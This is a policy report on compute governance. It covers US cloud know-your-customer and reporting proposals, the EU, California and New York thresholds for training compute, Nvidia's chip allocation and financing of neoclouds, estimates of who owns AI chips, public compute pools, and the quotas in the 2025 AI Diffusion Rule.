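A separate proposal, dated 29 January 2024, covered providers of "infrastructure as a service", the legal term for renting out computing hardware over a network. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that every US provider, and every foreign company reselling its services, would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and verifying the information they gave. Biden's order had already listed the minimum records for resellers: a customer's name and address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account.

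Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when they knew that a foreign customer's business could result in the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate. JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that the proposal left the technical definition of such a model to later notices.

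The cloud proposal did contain one power to restrict customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* reports that Commerce could have banned foreign accounts, or set conditions on them, where it had reasonable grounds to suspect malicious cyber activity. The power did not depend on how much compute a customer used.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before either proposal had become a final rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still lists the reporting rule among those at the final stage that September, although this may only mean that nobody had removed the entry. The Defense Production Act still gave BIS the power to ask for the information, but Biden's order no longer required BIS to collect it.

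The reports on AI training came only from Biden's order, but the identity checks had a second legal basis. Arnold & Porter (2024) traces them to an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, which told Commerce to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The revocation of Biden's order left Trump's in place. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in a copy collected in March 2025. The export rule of November 2026 brought back customer checks in another form. It makes chip suppliers ask about the customers of foreign data centres, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

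Trump's own order on advanced AI models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, instead selects models through a classified test of their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government asks developers to let it examine covered models for 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners, but developers can refuse.

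### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom |
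|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | That the model has passed the threshold or will pass it, within two weeks of knowing; later, any serious incidents | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; the largest developers also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
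| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Of the three laws, only the European one requires developers to tell a government that they have passed the threshold. In California, the threshold mainly determines which developers must follow the rest of the law. They must publish information about the safety of each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers can meet these requirements without disclosing how many chips they have.

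None of the three laws sets a reporting threshold for clusters. A company that builds a data centre with 200,000 AI chips and rents them all out does not have to report under any of them, because it is not developing a model.

### How long it takes to reach 10^26

An H100 that runs at 40% of its peak speed (a realistic rate for a large training run) does about 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second. For 10,000 of them,

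10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 25 million seconds ≈ 293 days

With 100,000 chips, the same job takes about 29 days. Either way, it uses about 70 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Suppose the developer rents the chips in equal shares from four cloud providers.

| | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | 293 days | 29 days |
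| Chips at each provider | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Chip-hours on each provider's bill | 17.5 million | 17.5 million |
| FLOP at each provider | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Peak speed at each provider (16-bit) | 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s |

Each provider sees a large customer that has used a quarter of the compute in Biden's threshold, on a cluster well below 10^20 FLOP/s. The developer knows the total and would still have to report it under a law that applies to developers. Splitting the work therefore matters mainly when the government relies on cloud providers for this information because the developer is abroad or officials don't trust the developer's reports.

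In some cases, Biden's order would not have required a provider to report this run even without a split. Until Commerce chose another definition, a provider had to report a foreign customer's training run only if it used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. The customer with 10,000 H100s would never have met the second condition, however long it trained. A cluster of 100,000 H100s in one building would have been about 1% below the required speed if officials counted 16-bit operations, and well above it if they counted 8-bit ones.

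### Know-your-customer checks for cloud firms

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gave the most detailed early plan for closing these gaps. Cloud providers would run thorough know-your-customer (KYC) checks, an idea borrowed from banking, on any customer whose compute use was about to pass a threshold. The threshold would be a total number of operations, initially around the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Providers already charge by the chip-hour, so they could estimate a customer's operations from its bills.

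A provider would collect the customer's registration documents and tax number, a list of its directors, and the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of its key staff and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a person who controls a company or owns at least 25% of it, even if the register names another company. The provider would check these details against government records, ask what the compute was for, and watch for later changes, such as when a customer that said it was running a model seemed to be training one.

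Providers would have to report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day needed. Egan and Heim also proposed one measure that would have worked as a cap, with BIS requiring a licence before a provider could give an organisation on the Entity List more compute than the threshold.

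They opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services. They argued that US companies would lose business, Chinese developers would turn to other suppliers, and the United States would no longer be able to see what those developers were doing. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller can't recall an exported chip. This comparison seems strong to me, though it assumes that the provider is willing to give up a very large customer.

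Banking also shows how reporting rules can fail. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers spread their money over several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. The four-provider example is structuring with chip-hours instead of money.

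### What a cloud provider can and cannot see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue more broadly that cloud companies should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Governments mostly depend on what developers report about themselves, and developers have reasons to leave things out. A cloud provider is a second source of information. Heim and colleagues compare it to an airline, which has to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. They propose that providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers claim, and cut off customers that break the rules.

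A provider's bills show who is paying, for which chips and for how many hours. The provider also knows how it has connected the chips, which helps distinguish training from inference, since a large training run needs many chips with fast links between them. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use billing and basic technical data to tell what type of work a customer is doing and how much compute it takes, without reading the customer's code or data.

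Even the amount of computation is an estimate. A bill for 70 million H100-hours corresponds to 10^26 operations if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, 7.5 × 10^25 at 30%, and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%. A provider without data on the speed the chips reached could easily misjudge whether a customer crossed the threshold.

The provider cannot tell what data a model is being trained on, or whether the developer has run a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's files. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. Heim and colleagues hope that later versions of the technology will let customers prove specific facts about their work while keeping the rest secret, but they say this needs more research.

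Some of the largest AI developers own their data centres, which is a harder problem for the intermediary idea. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of compute as well, so that Google, for example, would have to keep records on its own AI teams. That would close a legal gap, but the government would again rely on the developer's own account.

### Joining the reports

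Detecting work spread over several providers requires combining their records. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information with each other, but note that US antitrust law may restrict this because the providers are competitors. They ask the government to publish guidance on what it would allow.

Providers could instead report to a government office, so that competitors wouldn't see each other's customer lists. Every provider would need to report the customer's verified beneficial owner, the chip-hours by type of chip, and the dates. Providers would also need to report customers well below the final threshold. If they reported every customer above 10^25 FLOP, the office would receive four reports of 2.5 × 10^25 in the example, which it could match by owner and add up to 10^26. If they reported only customers above 10^26, it would receive no reports.

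The combined figure, though, measures a customer's total compute, not the compute used for a single model. A company that trained four separate models of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have the same total as one that trained a single model of 10^26. To tell these cases apart, the office would have to ask the customer or look for other evidence, such as heavy traffic between the four sites during training. It would also miss any provider in a country that did not share records, which is one reason Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

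### Is training compute a good trigger?

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold, just as they weaken a fixed cap. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, matching the performance of a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly. They think efficiency gains may require lowering it, but raising it may become reasonable if society gets better at handling the risks.

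Meanwhile, the leading developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold also covers more of them every year. In September 2024, BIS thought that all or virtually all models in use fell below 10^26. Regular review is a sensible response to both problems, but the history of the Cold War computer limits gives some reason to doubt that officials will carry it out. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, while the state legislature has to change California's.

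Developers also spend more and more compute after the main training run. Some of this goes into further training, which the European and Californian laws count towards their thresholds. Compute used for inference adds nothing to a model's training total, although a model can often give better answers if it works on a problem for longer. Egan and Heim leave inference outside their scheme but suggest that governments might want to oversee it later. A cluster threshold partly fills this gap because it covers the machines whatever they are used for, so its absence from the newer laws is a greater loss.

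Training a model across several distant sites weakens cluster thresholds. BIS's proposal to count connected machines in different buildings as one cluster would have helped where the links were fast enough, but not where developers had found ways to train over slower ones. A training threshold still works in that case if the developer reports honestly or someone can combine the providers' records.

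The privacy objection is strongest against any scheme that requires providers to inspect customers' work. Egan and Heim cite the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple as an example of how badly technology companies and the public can react to such demands. Egan and Heim, like Heim and colleagues, reply that providers already have the chip-hour figures and need not look at any code. This reply works well for customers' models. It is weaker for directors whose home addresses and birth dates would be recorded, or for a company that does not want the government to know when its next large training run starts.

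The burden on small customers depends almost entirely on whether a rule has a threshold. Even at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $140 million, and a customer who can pay that can also handle the paperwork. But the 2024 cloud proposal required identity checks on foreign customers of every size, including a foreign student renting one chip for an afternoon. Banks are a discouraging precedent. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

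Lower thresholds for dangerous fields would bring the burden back. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100s reach the 10^23 operations in Biden's threshold for biological models in about 29 days, a training run many university laboratories could afford. Egan and Heim accept that some much smaller models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They would leave those models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to include them would cover far too many harmless projects.

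Testing a model's capabilities, as Trump's 2026 order proposes, is a more direct way to find dangerous models than measuring training compute. But a model can't be tested before it exists, and someone has to decide which of the many thousands of models to test. Developers can usually estimate the compute for a large run months in advance, and BIS wanted them to report such runs up to six months ahead. The EU combines the two approaches. The Commission can apply its stricter rules to a model below 10^25 FLOP because of its capabilities, and a developer above the threshold can argue that those rules should not apply to its model.

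## How chipmakers, cloud firms and public programmes ration capacity, 2023 to 2026

Export limits and reporting laws leave most buyers free to order as many AI chips as they like, but whether and when the chips arrive depends on the seller. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, demand for Nvidia's H100 exceeded supply by so much that customers waited many months for delivery. Nvidia says it kept its quoted prices and made customers queue, instead of raising prices until enough of them gave up, so it had to decide whom to supply first.

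### Nvidia's queue

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned on 12 November 2026 (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026), described several times how the company allocated its chips. "We allocate fairly," he told analysts on a call in February 2024, adding that Nvidia tried to avoid "allocating unnecessarily", meaning that it did not want chips to sit in storage (Robison, Fortune, 2024). Hargreaves Lansdown's *Demand for Nvidia's chips is so high* quotes him asking why anyone would allocate chips to a data centre that wasn't ready.

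In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang described how Nvidia allocates its chips. Nvidia first asks customers for forecasts, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. Customers secure a place in the queue only when they send a purchase order. Nvidia fills orders in the sequence they arrived, but may skip a customer whose building or other equipment isn't ready. Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because customers need to be able to rely on a quoted price.

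Nvidia's actions in 2026 fit this description fairly well. Its costs rose sharply, but it honoured the prices in existing orders and so expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). New prices were due in its next financial year. Scarcity does raise the price, then, but slowly and only for new orders.

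Large buyers get supply without paying extra. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, found that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

A queue like this favours buyers who can commit money early and build quickly. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, ordered $100 million worth of H100s in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and was renting them to customers in the first quarter of 2023. A university that applied for a grant after seeing ChatGPT would have joined the queue behind many companies. The readiness rule also favours buyers with early money, since they need a finished building with a power supply before they can earn anything from the chips.

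Nvidia does not publish its order book, so outsiders cannot check the queue. When Patel suggested that Nvidia had deliberately spread chips among neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda, Huang rejected this but said that CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale would not be where they are without Nvidia's support. Both statements could be true if the support was money and advice. But an investment that helps a company finish its data centre sooner also moves it up a queue that depends on readiness.

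The order matters a great deal to customers because they compete with each other. As Fortune (2024) observed, a chip that goes to one customer is unavailable to its rivals. Huang spoke openly about the resulting tension in September 2024.

### What holds supply back

In 2023 the tightest limit was advanced packaging at TSMC. Huang told Patel that the industry doubled packaging capacity several times over two years and that supply was now in fairly good shape. Nvidia was still paying for more capacity in November 2026. It had agreements worth nearly $3 billion with one packaging company, Amkor, and was investing billions more at another, SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit, was to expand the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its previous level.

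By 2026 memory was the worse problem. The companies that make high-bandwidth memory also make the ordinary memory in phones and computers, and the two compete for factory space, so a shortage of one spreads to the other. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further. She acknowledged that building AI data centres was a large part of the cause. Nvidia expected supply to limit its growth until at least January 2028.

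Her forecasts give a rough idea of the gap. Customers' plans implied that Nvidia's business would double in the following financial year, while Nvidia expected it to grow by about 70%. Nvidia could therefore supply about $170 of every $200 of hardware that customers wanted, leaving 15% of demand unmet. In November it raised its growth forecast to 75%, which would reduce the gap to 12.5%. The true gap may be smaller, because customers that expect to receive only part of what they request have a reason to ask for more than they need.

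Processor wafers may also become harder to get, because AI chip designers can gain supply by outbidding phone makers only while phone makers still hold a large share of the wafers. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would take 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

Huang thought none of these shortages would last more than two or three years, since suppliers can copy a factory once they know there is demand. He worried more about electricity, and about finding enough plumbers and electricians. A chip seller has an interest in saying that chips are not the real problem, but CoreWeave's experience gives him some support. In late 2025 it installed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newest chips within weeks of getting access to the buildings, which had been late.

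### Paying for a place

Nvidia also has to queue for supplies, and it secures its place by committing to purchases in advance. Its commitments for components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that multi-year memory contracts account for most of the latest increase, and that $203 billion falls due in the financial year ending in January 2028. Kress indicated that Nvidia might also prepay suppliers, which would give them cash to build with before they deliver.

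These promises protect the supplier. If AI companies lose interest, a memory maker that built a factory for Nvidia is still paid, and Nvidia is left with the parts. The promises also put smaller chip designers at a disadvantage, because another buyer may have already reserved the next two years of memory output. When Patel suggested that this was Nvidia's main advantage over competitors, Huang agreed that it was one of the things they would find hard to do.

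Cloud companies ration capacity by selling the same chip on different terms. A customer can reserve capacity for one or more years at a discount, or pay a higher hourly rate for whatever is free that day. The cheapest option is interruptible ("spot") capacity, which the provider can take back when a better-paying customer wants it, with two minutes' warning in Amazon's case. A developer can still train a model on spot capacity by saving progress often, although an interruption on one chip may stop all the others working on the same job. In October 2023 Amazon introduced short reservations for AI customers, who could book up to 512 H100s for up to two weeks, as much as eight weeks ahead.

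The largest deals are usually take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. Lenders like these contracts because they give a neocloud a predictable income. Kress said lenders typically want a long-term commitment from one customer before they will finance a data centre, which forces the neocloud to give that customer its whole capacity. As an alternative, Nvidia guarantees a minimum income on part of the data centre in return for a share of any rental income above that minimum.

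A simplified example, with invented terms, makes the difference clear. Suppose a neocloud installs 1,000 chips, and its loan, electricity and staff cost $16 million a year. It charges $3 per chip-hour, the rate that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With every chip rented all year, it would earn

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $26.3 million

Under its guarantee, Nvidia tops up the neocloud's income to $12 million if it falls short and takes 20% of any income above that. Under the take-or-pay contract, a single AI developer pays about $20.1 million a year, or $2.30 per chip-hour, for all the capacity, used or not. The table shows the neocloud's annual profit or loss in millions of dollars.

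| Share of chip-hours in demand | No long-term contract | Nvidia guarantee | Take-or-pay with one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +7.7 | +5.3 | +4.1 |
| 60% | −0.2 | −1.0 | +4.1 |
| 30% | −8.1 | −4.0 | +4.1 |

With no contract, the neocloud bears the whole risk of idle chips. Nvidia shares that risk under the guarantee, earning $2.3 million in the good year and paying out $4.1 million in the bad one. In the middle case the guarantee costs the neocloud money, because income is above the minimum but below its costs. The take-or-pay contract moves the risk to the developer, who pays about $2.56 per hour used if it uses 90% of the hours and $7.67 if it uses 30%. If the developer goes bankrupt, the risk returns to the neocloud and its lender.

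By November 2026 Nvidia had $32 billion of these revenue-sharing agreements with neoclouds. Customers rarely all disappear at once unless demand for AI has fallen everywhere. In that case, which the example does not cover, Nvidia would have to pay on many guarantees just as its own sales were dropping.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

NVIDIA told investors in August 2026 that it had put nearly $50 billion into leading AI developers. Kress said it did so because these companies were growing faster than their credit allowed. They had customers but lacked the long financial record that lenders want before financing a data centre.

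Nvidia also guarantees other parties' obligations, with a maximum exposure that Tom's Hardware puts at $118 billion. Of this, $105 billion supports a campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. The first phase should supply 4.25 gigawatts, more than twice the power of all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The campus will host only Nvidia's hardware, so Nvidia has in effect reserved that electricity for its own chips.

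Critics call this circular financing. Nvidia invests in a developer, the developer rents compute from a cloud company, and the cloud company uses the rent to buy chips from Nvidia. Part of the original investment comes back as revenue, which makes demand look stronger than it would if customers had to find all the money elsewhere. Kress answered that the developers have fast-growing businesses, and that other customers could use the chips if one developer failed. This is a good answer for the failure of one company, but it is less convincing for a general slump, when the other customers would also have spare chips. Nvidia expected the AI developers it supports in this way to account for about a quarter of its business in the following year.

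Companies that design their own chips, such as Google and Amazon, depend less on Nvidia's queue but still compete with Nvidia for packaging and memory. Epoch mentions an industry analyst's claim that Google could not get enough of its own TPUs and had to buy large quantities of Nvidia chips.

### Who holds the compute

The companies that can wait, prepay and build have ended up with most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The table gives approximate holdings, in millions of H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

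| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|
| Google | 5 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 |
| Amazon | 2.5 |
| Meta | 2.25 |
| Oracle | just over 1 |
| All Chinese companies, official purchases only | about 1 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |

Google leads because of its own chips, TPUs, which make up almost 4 million (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) of its 5 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025.

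The list changes when chips are counted by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the five largest AI developers, including all the compute they rent. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true number, according to Epoch AI's model.

| Developer, December 2025 | Central estimate (millions) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
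| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, under a third of the 20 million sold. Much of the rest is used to rank advertisements, recommend videos or serve other cloud customers. Some was not yet running. Epoch AI assumes a three-month delay between sale and operation, which would mean that only about 16 million were in use.

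These figures stop at the end of 2025 and are already out of date. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, when NVIDIA (2025) announced that "cloud GPUs are sold out". A year later, quarterly data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion.

### How outsiders estimate a company's chips

Hyperscalers seldom say how many chips they buy, so analysts and competitors estimate the number from public documents. For Microsoft, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide around half of its data-centre revenue. Bloomberg analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centres made up about 88% of that total, which gives Microsoft roughly 21% of data-centre revenue. Epoch applies this share to its estimate of all Nvidia chips sold.

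Large customers get a discount, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the money. If hyperscalers are half the market and pay 10% less, the correction is

(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06

Epoch then checks whether Microsoft could plausibly have spent that much on Nvidia hardware, given its reported capital spending. The same check led Epoch to raise Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because Meta's spending had grown too fast to fit the lower figure.

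Estimates of chip shipments can differ widely. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024. Meta had said that January that it planned to buy about 340,000, but it never confirmed how many it got. Press reports also need checking. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for a site in Texas, but that many chips would normally cost about $20 billion. Epoch suspects that the larger sum includes a later expansion or other equipment.

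CoreWeave's chip count is easier to estimate because the company has to file detailed accounts. It reported having 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The 197,000 extra chips therefore used 290 megawatts, or about 1,470 watts each including servers and networking, which is consistent with H100s. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch divided the increase by the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time and estimated that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 chips.

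To test this, Epoch calculated that a fleet of that size should have earned $4.9 billion at ordinary rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The close match is encouraging, but it depends on Epoch's assumptions about rental prices and how many chips had paying customers.

xAI published no such accounts, so Epoch estimates the capacity of the company's two main Memphis-area data centres as each part starts operating. This method misses chips that have arrived but are not yet running, and it is of little use for companies that rent space in someone else's building.

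Epoch AI runs its models thousands of times with different assumptions and reports the middle result and a range. For CoreWeave the range is only about 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents, which seems too narrow to me because it covers only the uncertainties Epoch chose to vary. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* points out that one company can be clearly ahead of another even if their ranges overlap, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would raise or lower every customer's estimate together.

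### Competition authorities and the suppliers' reply

In June 2024, France's competition authority warned that Nvidia could restrict supply, impose unfair terms or treat customers differently, and it singled out Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Owning part of a customer gives Nvidia a reason to supply that customer before its rivals.

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on similar partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The AI developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff thought this could make it harder for other developers to get compute and for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch providers. Britain's competition authority reviewed the same three partnerships and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation.

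When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025 China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects. US chipmakers probably cannot fully meet such a condition while American export controls forbid them to sell their best chips in China.

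Nvidia generally defends its allocation by saying that it serves whoever has ordered and is ready to install. Huang told Patel that when he invests in one AI developer he tries to invest in all of them, because he doesn't trust himself to pick winners. Kress described Nvidia as neutral because it does not own a cloud. Recent sales partly support them. In the quarter to October 2026, sales to neoclouds and other customers outside the hyperscalers grew 195% year on year, compared with 71% for hyperscalers. But hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds when their own data centres are full, so some of that growth still supplies hyperscalers.

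The readiness rule makes sense because a chip in a warehouse is no use to anyone, but a supplier could also use it as an excuse to favour a partner. To tell which is happening, an authority would need to know when each order was placed and delivered and whether the customer's building was ready, all of which Nvidia knows. Nvidia can also influence customers after delivery, and has reportedly limited how much Chinese business its cloud partners may take on.

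### Public pools

Governments have responded by buying or subsidising compute for people who would otherwise wait longest for it. They mostly do this as customers, without the power they would have in wartime to put their own orders first.

India subsidises rented chips through the IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024. Private cloud companies bid to supply capacity, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The original target was 10,000 chips. By late 2025 the government counted about 38,000, of several makes, at an average price of around 65 rupees (about $0.75) an hour. That is well under half the $2 an hour that Epoch assumes for an H100.

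In 2025 South Korea's government budgeted 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) to buy some 13,000 Nvidia chips, most of them from the Blackwell generation. That is about 110 million won ($80,000) per chip, including servers and other equipment. Three domestic companies, Naver, NHN and Kakao, were to install and run the chips. The government planned to start offering most of the capacity to universities and companies in 2026, at well below market rates.

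The European Union uses an organisation called EuroHPC to share out time on supercomputers that it owns jointly with member states. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres that combine a supercomputer with technical help for users. Small companies can apply for free time, and a fast procedure covers requests of up to 50,000 chip-hours, or about 69 chips for a month. Larger requests need a fuller review. The EU also plans several sites with around 100,000 chips each, and its first call for interest, in 2025, drew 76 proposals.

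Britain's AI Research Resource is free for the researchers it accepts. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and came into full service in July 2025. The government wants to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

The United States has relied more on donations. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, combines time on government supercomputers with credits from companies. Nvidia contributed $30 million worth of computing and support, and Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credits. Researchers submit proposals, and those selected pay nothing. The first awards, in May 2024, went to 35 projects, and the pilot had supported several hundred by 2025.

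These pools are tiny compared with the private fleets. The Indian and South Korean chips, JUPITER and Isambard-AI together come to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. CoreWeave alone had more than eight times their combined capacity.

Such a pool can still train a large model if the government gives one applicant a big share. India awarded the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% of peak speed, they could do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The award took up more than a tenth of the national pool, capacity that thousands of students and small companies could otherwise have shared.

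## Country quotas and conditional sales, January 2025 to 2026

On 13 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have limited the total AI compute most countries could import, in addition to the existing performance limit for each chip. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule days before that date. The administration later adopted a very different cap, which lets chipmakers sell some AI chips to China in proportion to their sales in the United States.

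### The quotas

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the 18 partners that joined the United States in the top tier. Most were NATO allies, and the rest included Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in the top tier could buy unlimited chips for use within it. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS still presumed it would refuse them licences. Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen.

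Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

The quota covered 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that chips below the performance limits, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count towards it. BIS would normally approve licences until a country had used up its quota and refuse them afterwards. It set up an online tally of the TPP it had licensed for each country, which it describes in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

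| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, after an agreement with the US government | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Approved middle-tier company, by the end of 2025 | about 1.6 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, by the end of 2027 | about 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year, as *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains. BIS did not subtract these chips from the country's quota. The exemption suited universities, but it was generous enough to cover about $42 million of H100s at $25,000 a chip. Thirty buyers that each used the whole exemption could import 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than their country's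 quota for three years.

Large data centre companies could apply to become "validated end users". Those approved no longer needed a licence for each shipment, and their chips did not count towards any country's quota. A company from the middle tier could get this status for particular sites, up to the limits in the table. A company from the top tier could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). US companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

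The rule limited what a middle-tier country could own much more tightly than what American companies could build there. Microsoft had roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Under the rule, it would have had to keep at least 1.75 million or so in the United States and about 2.6 million in the top tier as a whole, but it could have put about 245,000 in a country such as Malaysia, nearly five times Malaysia's own quota.

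CSIS describes the aim as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the leading developers, with 10^26 operations as the dividing line. The quota was too big to do this by itself. A government that put all 50,000 H100s in one cluster and ran them at 40% of peak speed would reach that line in

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days

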